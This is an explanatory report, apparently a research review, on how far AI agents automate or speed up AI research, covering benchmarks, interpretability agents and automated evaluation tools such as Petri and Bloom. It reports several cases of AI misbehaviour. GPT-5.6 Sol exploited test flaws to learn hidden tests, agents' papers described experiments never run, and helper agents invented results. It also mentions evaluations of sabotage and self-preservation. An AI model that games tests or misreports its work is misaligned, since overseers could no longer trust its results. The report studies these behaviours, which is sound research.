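A count closer to research results would list the ideas used in a new model and record what AI contributed to each. OpenAI's November update includes a rough version of this. According to Infobae, OpenAI's pretraining researchers, who work on the first and largest stage of training, credited people with all the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September, and said models had helped implement them. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex. One researcher credited it with key insights. Another said that the main idea was his own but had worked well only after Codex suggested a change.

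These are a few people's recollections, and researchers may be reluctant to credit a tool with their best idea. They are still informative because the change between the two models is in choosing ideas, to which agents had contributed little before. The recollections don't measure speed. AI could make research much faster by testing human ideas sooner, and TechRadar reports that researchers can now try out some experimental tools in one day instead of several.

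For both models, the researchers who worked on safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named. OpenAI's documented contributions to safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September, but the company attributes this to hiring and to existing staff moving into the area. The increase therefore reflects the greater effort OpenAI put into safety, and is only weak evidence of how much AI helped each person doing the work.

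## AI agents compared with human researchers on machine-learning tasks

Head-to-head tests measure what AI agents can do alone, which is hard to tell from company records because they mix the work of people and agents. An evaluator gives an agent and a human expert the same problem, files, computing power and time, then scores both results by the same rule. The results tell us more about automation than about uplift, because an agent that loses every contest may still save a researcher hours of typing, while one that wins may save her no time if her own problems differ from those in the test.

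### How the time limit can decide the winner

RE-Bench, which METR published in 2024, is the best-known test of this kind in machine learning. It has seven research-engineering problems, one of which is to make a fine-tuning script run faster. METR put every solution on a scale where the starting code scores 0 and a strong reference solution scores 1, then compared the best agents of the time with human experts:

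| Total time per problem | Higher score |
|---|---|
| 2 hours | Agents, by a factor of four |
| 8 hours | Humans, narrowly |
| 32 hours, over several attempts | Humans, by a factor of two |

In the same data, agents did four times as well as experts under a short time limit and half as well under a long one. The agents could write and test code much faster than people, who probably needed a good part of the first two hours to understand the problem. With more time, the experts improved a lot and the agents only a little.

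Those agents ran on 2024 models. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists more recent reports of agents beating human experts at optimising GPT-2-sized models and at improving the software around an automated research loop. These reports come from the organisations that ran the agents.

Time limits also affect how agents rank against one another. *ScienceIDE* (2026) tested fifteen agents on scientific tasks, with an hour for each task. After ten minutes, OpenAI's Astra had solved 49.6% of the tasks and Anthropic's Fable 25.9%, but Fable overtook Astra at about 31 minutes. Fable also cost more than twice as much per task, so giving the agents equal budgets in dollars instead of minutes could have changed the winner.

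Extra time seems to help most when an agent can use it to get feedback. In *AutoDataBench* (2026), agents write tasks that must be suitably difficult for another model, which they can check only by running that model on a draft. One agent scored 0.184 with a 45-minute limit and 0.541 with a 180-minute limit. On the AI research tasks in *ResearchGym* (2026), by contrast, most gains came early and progress typically levelled off after about nine hours. Agents then used much of their computing power on retries, debugging and experiments similar to ones they had already run.

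Evaluators have to choose a time limit, because an agent's score partway through a long run can differ from its score in a shorter one. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) tested one agent under several limits and found that its score at a given moment depended heavily on the limit it had been told. The ten-minute scores in *ScienceIDE* come from one-hour runs, so an agent told it had only ten minutes might have done better. Some agents also stop early. In *1GC-7RC* (2026), a set of seven machine-learning challenges, OpenAI's Codex used only about half its allotted time on average.

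### Anthropic's training-code test

Anthropic gives each new Claude model the same task before release. Claude gets code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. Anthropic says a skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

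Claude's 52-fold speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting code was, so it doesn't mean that Anthropic can train its models 52 times faster. For example, if the original code takes 520 seconds to run, a researcher might get it down to 130 seconds and Claude to 10. Had the test started from the researcher's version, Claude's speed-up would have been 13 instead of 52, even with the same final code. Engineers have presumably spent years improving the code that trains a company's main models, so there is less waste left to remove. Anthropic warns against reading the figure as a real-world training speed-up, and considers the comparisons between models and with a human more informative.

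However, the comparison with a human is looser than the one in RE-Bench. Anthropic states how long the human would need, but not how long Claude took, how many people the estimate is based on, or how far they would get in a week. Since experts in RE-Bench gained so much from extra time, the gap might narrow under a longer limit, but it would have to narrow a lot to change the conclusion that Claude is now better than most researchers at this job.

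The task suits an agent, though, because someone has already decided what to improve and how to check it, and every run returns a number that shows whether the last change helped.

### Choosing the next step

Anthropic's other test measures how well Claude chooses the next step when the goal is less precisely defined. Anthropic reviewed sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers had worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as why a model scored poorly on a benchmark. It picked 129 moments at which the researcher had taken a detour before getting back on track. For instance, a researcher might have spent an afternoon blaming the computing cluster for a strange result before noticing that the prompt was badly worded. Anthropic showed various Claude models the session up to the start of the detour and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see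 how the session ended, then judged whether the human or the AI had chosen the better step.

The judge preferred the suggestion from Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, 51% of the time. By April 2026, the figure for Mythos Preview was 64%. But the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time on a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher had already chosen well.

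Anthropic chose both sets with hindsight, so neither shows whether Claude has better judgement than a researcher. A sensible choice can still turn out badly, and any reasonable alternative then has a good chance of looking better. In the second set, the selection favours the human. We can see how much this matters by combining the two results. If *m* is the share of moments at which the researcher goes astray, the judge should prefer the AI's suggestion this often:

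share preferring AI = 0.64 × *m* + 0.20 × (1 − *m*)

If a researcher goes wrong at one moment in five, the judge would prefer the AI 29% of the time. The judge would prefer the AI more than half the time only if the researcher went wrong at more than two-thirds of all moments. This calculation is rough because many real decisions are neither clearly good nor clearly bad, and the 20% figure isn't specific to Mythos Preview. Still, it suggests that a researcher who handed every decision to Claude would usually get worse decisions.

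She might still benefit from a second opinion, particularly when she is stuck. That would be uplift without automation, and it would depend on whether she could recognise the better suggestion without knowing how the session ended.

The judge could see that the researcher's step had led to a detour, but nobody had tried the AI's suggestion, so it was comparing a known failure with an untested plan. It may also have favoured reasoning that resembled its own. Anthropic used the second set of moments to check for bias, and the low figure there rules out a judge that nearly always sides with Claude, though the judge could still have a milder preference.

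The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative than either figure alone because both models were tested on the same 129 moments. With a sample this small, each percentage could be off by eight or nine points, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain.

### Whole research projects

A project involves many such decisions, and an early mistake can spoil all the later work. To test whether agents could handle a project, Kirgis and colleagues took the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The first question was whether a language model's personality traits can be separated and controlled by changing its weights, the numbers it learns in training. The second was how to detect when a model that works on tables of data has become less accurate because the data have changed.

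An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 of model use and additional credits for experiments. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers as they would a conference submission. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation. The agents couldn't look up the answers because the original papers weren't public. The reviewers had spent months on the same questions.

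The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. The only technical problem that needed a person was a bug in the software that ran the agents. Of the 11 project collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand, nine had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

The reviewers nevertheless rejected both papers, giving them 2 and 1 on a six-point scale. The agents' first ideas were good and resembled the ones the authors had started with, but the agents tested them on small or artificial datasets and gave up on the most ambitious ones within ten hours. The agent working on tables tried six approaches in the first 14 hours, then wrote a paper arguing that the kind of detector it had been looking for couldn't work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called the argument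 a "proof by example" fallacy.

The agents failed despite receiving feedback. Their AI reviewers raised many of the objections that the human experts later made, and the agents' own review process never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims when they needed to start again. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, so they didn't fail for lack of resources. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it made the opposite mistake and spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. Its paper had many of the same weaknesses.

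Two projects are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. They had also answered the questions themselves and might have marked down approaches that differed from their own. One of them, David Africa, already believed that AI was automating execution but not judgement. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that some of their core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. They published the reviews and one of the two AI-written papers so that other experts could disagree.

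Blind peer review would avoid some of these biases, and a few AI-written papers have passed it. In 2025, one of three papers by the AI Scientist-v2 system scored above a workshop's acceptance threshold. But reviewers often disagree. When two NeurIPS committees assessed the same papers, they reached different decisions on about a quarter of them. A developer can also submit many papers and announce only the ones that were accepted.

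Newer models have done no better on a stricter test. For *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked scientists, most of them from American national laboratories, to propose follow-ups to their own papers and list the conditions a good follow-up would have to meet. Most of the 15 topics are in physics, chemistry and materials science, though a few concern machine learning for scientific problems. Nine agents, including ones running GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each wrote a paper on every topic. None of the 135 papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they described work the agent had never done, didn't match their own code, or reported numbers inconsistent with the logs.

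Astra did best on integrity, passing on 11 of its 15 papers, but it was also the judge. The test has no human baseline, and because a paper had to satisfy every item on its list, some papers by capable scientists might also fail. The missing baseline matters less for the integrity failures, because an honest researcher should be able to avoid reporting experiments that never happened.

Kirgis and colleagues found much less dishonesty. Their agents dropped attractive claims that the evidence contradicted. Helper agents invented or misreported results five times, but the main agent, which was told to check their work, caught all five. This suggests that some integrity problems are easier to fix than poor judgement, perhaps by adding a checking step.

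How much the rejections matter for automation depends on how AI research makes progress. Anthropic argues that big new ideas are rare and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, work that Claude does well. Kirgis and colleagues concede that they don't know how much of the work at leading companies needs open-ended research of the kind they tested. If Anthropic is right, agents could greatly speed up capabilities research even if experts still reject their papers. Alignment research would benefit less wherever it lacks an agreed score to improve.

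### What happens when tests become too easy

A benchmark stops being informative once agents get nearly everything right. On CORE-Bench, in which an agent reruns the code behind a published paper to reproduce its results, agents succeeded roughly 20% of the time in 2024 and had saturated the benchmark 15 months later. A high score can also be misleading if the test omits part of the task. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max scored 93% on a version of PaperBench, a test of replicating AI papers, but that version grades the code without checking that it runs or reproduces the paper's findings.

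*ARE-bench* (Lin, Ren and colleagues, 2026) uses 75 requests from researchers' real sessions with agents and restores each project's files to their state at the time, including abandoned drafts and failed attempts. In one task, an agent had to repair a training script. Two repairs got the training running again, but one also changed parts of the method that the project's reference paper required. A test that checked only whether the script ran would have passed both repairs.

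Three of the seven models completed about 69% of the tasks when Lin and colleagues checked only the requested output and general good practice. When they also checked whether the work respected earlier decisions and existing files, the rates fell to between 28% and 40%. The best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, passed every check on 66% of tasks. A researcher who knows her own project would presumably make fewer such mistakes, but Lin and colleagues don't report a human score.

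METR's time horizon was meant to avoid a fixed ceiling by measuring difficulty in human working time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then fits a curve to each model's successes and failures. With time on a logarithmic scale, the curve has this form:

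chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β × (log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)))

Here *t* is how long the task takes a person, and β is how steeply success falls each time *t* doubles. The 50% horizon, *h*, is the value of *t* at which the chance of success is one half. The agent usually finishes a task several times faster than a person would.

METR times people who are new to the task, so an expert working on her own project would probably need less time. GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of a little over two hours, but on tasks of about that length it always succeeded at roughly a third and always failed at another third. A researcher who learned which tasks it could do reliably could get more use from it than the 50% suggests.

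The ceiling returns when a model can do nearly all the tasks. If the longest tasks take a person 16 hours and a model succeeds at 80% of them, its horizon is longer than 16 hours, but how much longer depends on β. The formula gives 42 hours if β is 1 and 109 hours if β is 0.5. METR warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had, and reported only that Mythos Preview's horizon was at least 16 hours.

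Cheating makes the problem worse. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic setup. The model sometimes exploited flaws in the test environment, for example to find out what the hidden tests were checking. METR's estimate of the horizon depended on how it counted those attempts:

| How METR counted cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
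|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR usually counts cheating as failure, which can understate what a model could do if it tried to solve the task without cheating. Counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving it out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most at this level. METR considered none of the three resulting figures robust. It instead based its conclusion that GPT-5.6 Sol couldn't fully automate AI research and development on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied.

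METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), uses longer and more open-ended tasks. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. However, the human baseline becomes less certain as tasks get longer, because paying several experts to spend weeks on the same problem is expensive. METR was already relying on estimates for some of its older tasks because it had no reliable human times.

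Naam argues that tests a computer can score are biased towards clear-cut work. METR's update also covers tasks that need more judgement, on which the models did much worse. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Tests that need judgement are harder to saturate or exploit, but they take a lot of experts' time. Kirgis and colleagues could study only two papers because each review took days.

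## AI agents that explain what happens inside models

Interpretability research studies what the parts of a trained network do. An alignment researcher who suspects that a model behaves better when it recognises a test could look for an internal unit that becomes active when a text resembles a test. If switching that unit off changes the model's behaviour, she has learned something about the cause that comparing answers alone couldn't show. Some of this work should suit agents, because an agent can check a guess about a unit by running the network again.

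Explaining what happens inside a model also takes a lot of labour. Each neuron in a language model produces a number, called an activation, for every token of text. To find out what a neuron responds to, researchers traditionally read the passages that activated it and looked for a common pattern. GPT-2 XL, a small model by current standards, has 307,200 neurons. Components also work together in circuits, and explaining a single circuit has typically taken several researchers substantial time, as Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) note in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*.

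### Explaining neurons with GPT-4

The best-known early attempt to automate this work is by Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. They worked at OpenAI, which presented the project as part of a plan to automate alignment research itself. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in the course notes *Automated Interpretability*, describe the procedure:

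1. GPT-2 XL reads 50,000 passages, and the researchers keep the 20 that activate a given neuron most.
2. GPT-4 sees these passages with the activation of each token and writes a short explanation, such as "words for animals".
3. Another copy of GPT-4 sees only the explanation and some text, and predicts the neuron's activation at each token.
4. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. It is 1 if they rise and fall together exactly and 0 if they are unrelated.

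Suppose a neuron responds to animals and to people who look after them. Here are its activations on a five-token sentence, with the predictions that two imperfect explanations might produce:

| | The | vet | weighed | our | kitten | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual activation | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 8 | |
| Predicted from "words for cats" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0.88 |
| Predicted from "nouns" | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0.92 |

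To get the first score, we subtract each row's average from its entries, multiply the two rows token by token and add the products, which gives 56. We then divide by √(51.2 × 80), where 51.2 and 80 measure how much each row varies, to get 0.875.

"Nouns" gets the highest score here, although it is a poor explanation, because this sentence contains no nouns that leave the neuron inactive. If we add "The table needed new legs", on which the neuron stays at zero, the score for "nouns" falls to 0.57, while "words for cats" stays at 0.88. So the score depends heavily on which text the researchers use.

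Most of GPT-4's explanations scored poorly. Just over 1,000 neurons, about one in 300, had an explanation that scored at least 0.8, and most of those neurons were "not very interesting", according to OpenAI's summary, also called *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. Bills and colleagues also paid contractors to write explanations, which were better than GPT-4's, though the summary doesn't give the size of the gap. Scores fell sharply when the researchers tried to explain larger models, which was discouraging because the method was meant to keep up with AI progress.

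A high score also doesn't show how a neuron affects the model's output. In OpenAI's example, a neuron that activates on full stops might make the model capitalize the next word, or it might help to count sentences. The explanation "activates on full stops" would score well in either case. Bills and colleagues also used a stricter test, replacing the neuron's real activations with the predicted ones and measuring how much the model's output changed. But this took a lot of compute, so they mostly used correlation. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) later examined the explanations in which GPT-4 was most confident and found high error rates and little or no sign that the neurons had the causal role described.

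### Cheaper labels for millions of features

One reason for the low scores is that a neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore turned to sparse autoencoders, small networks that express a model's activations as a combination of a few "features" from a very large set. A feature is more likely than a neuron to correspond to one concept, but there can be millions of features.

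Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, made the scoring cheaper by asking an easier question. Their scoring model only has to separate text that activates the feature from text that doesn't, so an explanation as vague as "nouns" is penalised for all the nouns that the feature ignores. They compared their methods with the older simulation method, and asked people to rate 81 explanations against 700 short texts:

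| Scoring method | What the scoring model does | Cost per 100,000 features | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Picks the texts that activate the feature | $588 | 0.59 |
| Fuzzing | Picks the texts in which the right tokens are marked | $676 | 0.69 |
| Simulation | Predicts the activation of every token | $3,600 to $18,700 | 0.60 |

The cheap methods agreed with people about as well as the expensive one. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B wrote the explanations, which were similar in quality to a human's. By 2024, then, AI had roughly caught up with people at writing short descriptions of what activates a feature.

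EleutherAI, the research group behind most of this work, estimated that explaining 1.5 million GPT-2 features this way would cost $1,300, compared with about $200,000 using earlier methods. Checking the explanations can cost much more than writing them. Paulo and colleagues put the cost of writing a million explanations at $200, but at their prices, scoring them by detection would cost nearly $6,000.

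This is an extreme case of task substitution, because no laboratory would have paid people to label a million features. At five minutes each, labeling them would take about 40 years of full-time work. The labels could still be valuable, for instance if researchers can search them for features related to deception.

The labels can also fail to describe what a feature causes. Paulo and colleagues found a feature that makes the model write words about reputation, although no simple description fits the text that activates it. They tested for such cases by turning features up and checking whether an explanation matched the change in the model's output. Features whose labels scored poorly on fuzzing tended to do slightly better on this test, so some features that look meaningless may need a different kind of explanation.

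### The first agents that ran experiments

In all these methods, a person decides what evidence the model sees. *FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) instead lets an agent choose its own evidence. It contains more than 2,000 small functions built to imitate parts of a network. One function, for example, returns a country's capital unless the country is in South America. The agent can try any input before describing the rule. The best agent failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately, often because it found the general pattern but missed the exceptions, as an agent would if it tested the capitals function only on countries outside South America.

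A related group built MAIA in 2024 to study models that process images. MAIA ran on a version of GPT-4 and could generate or edit pictures to test a hypothesis. For example, it could remove the dog from a photograph to see whether a neuron still responded. The researchers gave people the same instructions and tools, which makes this comparison fairer than most in the field. Atkinson and Feucht report that, for artificial neurons whose correct descriptions were known, human judges slightly preferred MAIA's descriptions to human-written ones.

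When another team reran MAIA with a newer model for *Beyond Top Activations* (2025), it paid about $65 per 100 neurons for one network and $116 for another. It also had to repeat the experiment for 10 to 20 of every 100 neurons because the first run produced no description. At about a dollar per neuron, MAIA costs far less than a researcher's time but thousands of times more than a label from Paulo and colleagues' method. An agent like this therefore makes more sense for the few neurons that someone has a reason to study.

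### Checking agents against published circuits

More recent agents explain circuits, which take researchers longer to explain, so agents could save them more time. Haklay and colleagues built one on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and tested it on six published circuit analyses by human researchers. The agent received a list of the components in each circuit and had to work out what each one did. It could look at which parts of the input a component attended to, read off what the model was about to predict at each stage, or replace a component's activations with those from a different prompt. It used an average of 14 tool calls per component. GPT-5 then tried to match each of the agent's explanations to one from the original paper.

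The agent's explanations often, but not consistently, agreed with the published ones. But the agent did no better than the same model did when it was given a fixed set of experimental results in a single request and couldn't run more experiments. Either the agent's experiments added little or the test couldn't measure what they added. Haklay and colleagues found several reasons to distrust the test.

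Some of the published answers were doubtful. An earlier paper had called one component a "previous-token head", meaning it attends to the token just before the current one. The agent's experiments didn't consistently support this. When the researchers checked 150 ordinary passages, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of them. An agent that reported this accurately would have lost marks for disagreeing with the experts.

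Claude had also memorised at least one answer. The best-known of the six circuits completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". When asked about this circuit, Claude listed its components and their roles without running any experiments. The judge, GPT-5, also showed signs of having memorised them. Claude's memorisation would have been easy to overlook, because during the analysis it never mentioned recognising the task, mostly avoided the original paper's terms and still got some components wrong. For another circuit, Claude could guess an explanation close to the published one.

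To see how much the agent relied on memory, Haklay and colleagues mixed its experimental results with shuffled ones. Its accuracy barely changed until the shuffled share passed 70%, then dropped substantially. The drop shows that the agent didn't rely on memory alone. The stable accuracy before it is harder to interpret, because the agent might have remembered the answer or been good at finding patterns in noisy data.

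They also tried a comparison that needs no answer key. If two components do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly affect the model, so a good grouping puts interchangeable components together and separates the rest. The experts' groupings scored highest on average over five tasks, at 0.13 on a scale from −1 to 1, compared with −0.01 for the agent's and −0.24 for random ones. The agent's groupings varied a lot between runs, and its best one beat the experts' on three of the five tasks. A researcher could run the agent many times and keep the highest-scoring grouping, but the experts' published groupings had only one attempt each.

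### Circuits with known answers

In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) avoided the problems of memorised and mistaken answers by using 84 small networks built to carry out known programs. One program tracks what fraction of the text so far is the letter x. Because the researchers had the programs, they knew what each of the 163 components was for.

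Their agent observes a component, proposes a role for it, and designs an experiment that could refute the proposal. If the experiment does refute it, the agent tries again. Khan and colleagues ran it with four models:

| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Components given the right one of five labels | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Quality of the written descriptions (0 to 1) | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
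| Circuits whose overall task it identified | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Code that ran without an error | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |

The label scores are less impressive than they look, because an agent that gave every component the most common label would get 44% right. The written descriptions are a harder test, and the best model scored only 0.59 on them. Two AI judges graded the descriptions, and the lower grade counted. Two people also graded a sample of 17 components for each model, and their grades agreed substantially with the AI judges'.

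The stronger models usually proposed sensible roles. They more often went wrong afterwards, by designing an incomplete test, writing code that failed or running out of attempts before settling the question. GPT-5.4 designed the soundest tests, but almost half of its code produced errors. Better coding ability, which has been improving quickly, should fix some of these failures. A test that would miss a false explanation is a worse problem, because the code runs and the result appears to confirm the explanation.

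Nobody gave these 84 circuits to human researchers under the same conditions, so we can't tell whether a person would score 0.6 or 0.95. Khan and colleagues also tried a circuit that adds three numbers in Llama 3 8B, an ordinary language model. Claude explained 8 of the circuit's 10 components correctly, while GPT-5.4 explained 6 correctly and 3 partly correctly. This is encouraging, but it is only one circuit, and human researchers had already published a description of it, so the models may again have memorised the answer.

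### Finding a feature that changes behaviour

Someone who wants to monitor or control a model often starts instead with a concept and needs to find the feature that represents it. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) tested ten agents on this task with 20 concepts, including Portuguese, job advertisements and descriptions of clinical symptoms. For each concept, an agent had to pick one of 131,072 features in Google's Gemma 2 9B model. The agents could write their own test sentences and see which features these activated.

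Tan and colleagues scored each choice in three ways. Prominence is how highly the feature ranks among all features on relevant text, where a score of 100 means it ranks as highly as an expert's choice. Selectivity is how well the feature separates relevant text from similar-looking text. Steering is how far the model's output moves towards the concept when the researchers turn the feature up.

| | Prominence | Selectivity | Steering | Overall |
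|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert reference | 100 | 98.9 | 57.8 | 85.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 74.3 | 92.9 | 30.3 | 65.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.4 | 91.9 | 29.0 | 65.4 |
| Grok 4.6 | 67.2 | 90.1 | 31.5 | 62.9 |

The agents came close to the experts at finding features that activate on the right text, but their features were only about half as good as the experts' at changing what the model wrote. Some of their mistakes were basic. In one run, Opus 5 wrote matching sentences in Portuguese, Spanish and English to find a feature for Portuguese, then chose one that responded more strongly to the English sentence (4.5) than to the Portuguese one (3.8). The same model was more careful with the concept "cat". It found a feature that responded to sentences about cats, tested it on "copycat killer" and "catalytic converter", and correctly rejected it when it responded to those too, because it was detecting the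 letters c-a-t.

The steering gap probably overstates how far agents are behind people. The "expert" is a fixed set of features from Neuronpedia, a public library, where at least one of them was already a preset for steering. The agents could measure only activations during their search, so they couldn't test steering before choosing features. A human expert with the same restriction might also have struggled.

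The overall score can also hide a useful result. On Portuguese, GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 64 overall against the expert's 95, because the feature it found activated too weakly to rank highly. But that feature steered the model slightly better than the expert's (88.8 against 85.0), so it would have suited someone who wanted to make the model write Portuguese.

A fairer comparison would give interpretability researchers and agents the same unpublished circuit or concept, the same tools and the same time, and have judges grade the answers without knowing who wrote them. It would also include researchers working with an agent, to measure uplift. The most useful result might be how long they needed to find an explanation that passed a test they hadn't seen.

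### From explanations to safety

Even perfect feature labels would leave much of the safety problem unsolved. A feature called "deception" might activate when the model reads a story about a liar, when it notices a user's mistake or when it is about to mislead someone. Only the last case is a warning sign, and researchers need experiments on the model's behaviour to tell the three apart. Atkinson and Feucht argue that the hard parts of interpretability are mainly conceptual, because researchers don't yet know which units to interpret or what kind of explanation they want. If so, agents that produce explanations faster won't solve the main problem, though they might let researchers try out more ideas about what to look for.

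*Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes the most ambitious system so far, which tries to cover the whole process. The system, also called Mechanist, proposes hypotheses about how models work, tests them and revises them, while people set the goals. To check its reliability, the researchers gave it the main claim from each of 16 interpretability papers, without the paper or its code, and asked it to design experiments to test the claim. Three experts scored its use of data, experimental design, execution and analysis between 83% and 92%, about 9 to 13 points above Claude Code. On safety topics, they gave it only 67%. The researchers compared it only with other AI systems, not with people, so these scores don't show whether it matches a competent researcher.

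Mechanist also produced a safety result that matters to companies that rely on filtering to clean their training data. Researchers already knew that a model can pass on a trait through training data that seems unrelated to that trait. Mechanist trained a "teacher" model to give unsafe laboratory advice, kept only the answers that a filter judged safe, and trained a "student" model on those. The student gave unsafe answers to 48.6% of questions that included images, compared with 18.3% for a student whose teacher had no unsafe training. Mechanist got this result by training models and testing their answers, without needing to look inside them.

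Its main result about internal mechanisms is further from practical use. Mechanist identified components that help a model distinguish what is true from what someone believes, such as where James thinks the World Cup final will take place. Strengthening the right components improved accuracy by 15.3 percentage points in a model with 410 million parameters, 8.8 points in one with 1 billion and 3.5 points in one with 2.8 billion. Three models are too few to establish that the gains shrink as models grow, but the models companies worry about are far larger than these.

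Agents may not yet gain much from looking inside models. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), current tools give interpretability agents no clear advantage. These tools include activation oracles, which are models that answer questions about another model's activations. Some agents, including many auditing agents, investigate a model using only its behaviour.

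## AI agents that write evaluations and audit models

In alignment research, an evaluation tests how a model tends to behave. Suppose the researcher from earlier sections wants to know whether a model flatters people who show it bad business plans. She has to define flattery, write scenarios in which a model might flatter someone, run the model on them and grade its answers. She also has to check that her test measures flattery and not ordinary politeness. An audit is broader, because the auditor looks for whatever is wrong with a model without knowing the flaw in advance.

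Agents now do most of the middle steps:

| Step | Who does it with current tools |
|---|---|
| Define the behaviour | The researcher |
| Write scenarios | An agent, from the researcher's brief or description |
| Run the model | An agent, which plays the user and simulates the files and tools |
| Grade the results | An AI judge, with the researcher reading a selection |
| Check validity | Mostly the researcher, with some help from AI filters |

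Language models have written test material since at least 2022, when Ethan Perez and colleagues used one model to generate prompts that might provoke harmful answers from another. Later that year, in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, Perez and a larger team had models write the questions for whole evaluations. These were mostly short questions with fixed answers, which are easy to grade but can't show what a model does over a long task with files and tools.

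### Petri and Bloom

Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) introduced an open-source tool for testing models in longer, simulated situations. It works like this:

1. The researcher writes a "seed instruction", usually a paragraph describing the scenario. In one, the auditor poses as a hospital administrator, and the files reveal that the hospital shuts down AI systems that recommend expensive treatments.
2. An auditor agent invents the files, tools and people, then talks to the target model. If the target refuses something, the auditor can rewind the conversation and try another approach.
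3. A judge model picks out the important passages and scores the conversation from 1 to 10 on 36 qualities, such as deceiving the user.
4. The researcher reads the highest-scoring conversations and revises the instructions.

Anthropic's announcement of Petri shows it replacing four tasks that researchers did by hand: building environments, running models, reading transcripts and combining the results. The announcement gives one direct time comparison, for a test of whether models rely on their written reasoning. The auditor edits the reasoning to point to the opposite answer, then checks whether the model's answer changes. Building this test from scratch took more than an afternoon, and rebuilding it with Petri took about 15 minutes. But the team had spent much of the original time working out the right prompts, so some of the time saved probably came from doing the job a second time.

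Anthropic found that models were poor at inventing realistic scenarios from scratch, though good at producing variations on a person's idea. They could also accidentally spoil a test. In a study of whether a model would report wrongdoing on its own initiative, the auditor model sometimes asked it leading questions such as "Are there any authorities that should know?", so the study instead tested whether the model would respond to a hint.

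The most interesting result of that study also depended on people. After reading the transcripts, the researchers suspected that models were playing a part in what looked like a story. Petri made it easy to run the control they designed, in which a company secretly dumped clean water into the ocean and the files stated that this was harmless. Models still sometimes tried to report the dumping.

Petri is for exploring, and *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes a companion tool that measures how often a known behaviour occurs. The researcher supplies a description of the behaviour and, optionally, example conversations. One agent works out what to measure, a second writes scenarios, a third runs them and a judge scores the results. The main metric is the share of conversations that score at least 7 out of 10.

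Gupta and colleagues used Bloom to build evaluations of four behaviours, including sabotage and self-preservation, and ran them on 16 models. They say the evaluations took only a few days to conceive, refine and generate. They don't say how long the same work would have taken by hand, and they might have built fewer evaluations or none without Bloom.

To check Bloom's validity, its developers told a model to adopt one of ten quirks, such as growing more peppy as a conversation went on, and compared it with the same model without the instruction. Bloom distinguished the two versions for nine quirks. The exception was self-promotion, which the model did just as much without the instruction.

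A low score can also mean that the tester was bad at provoking the behaviour. When GPT-5 ran the conversations for the "peppy" quirk, the scores of the two versions of the model differed by only about 1 point, compared with about 6 points when other models ran them. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026), a later test using Petri, found that results can also depend on what background information the auditor receives. So a researcher who finds little flattery needs to try another tester before concluding that the model doesn't flatter.

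### How well AI judges agree with people

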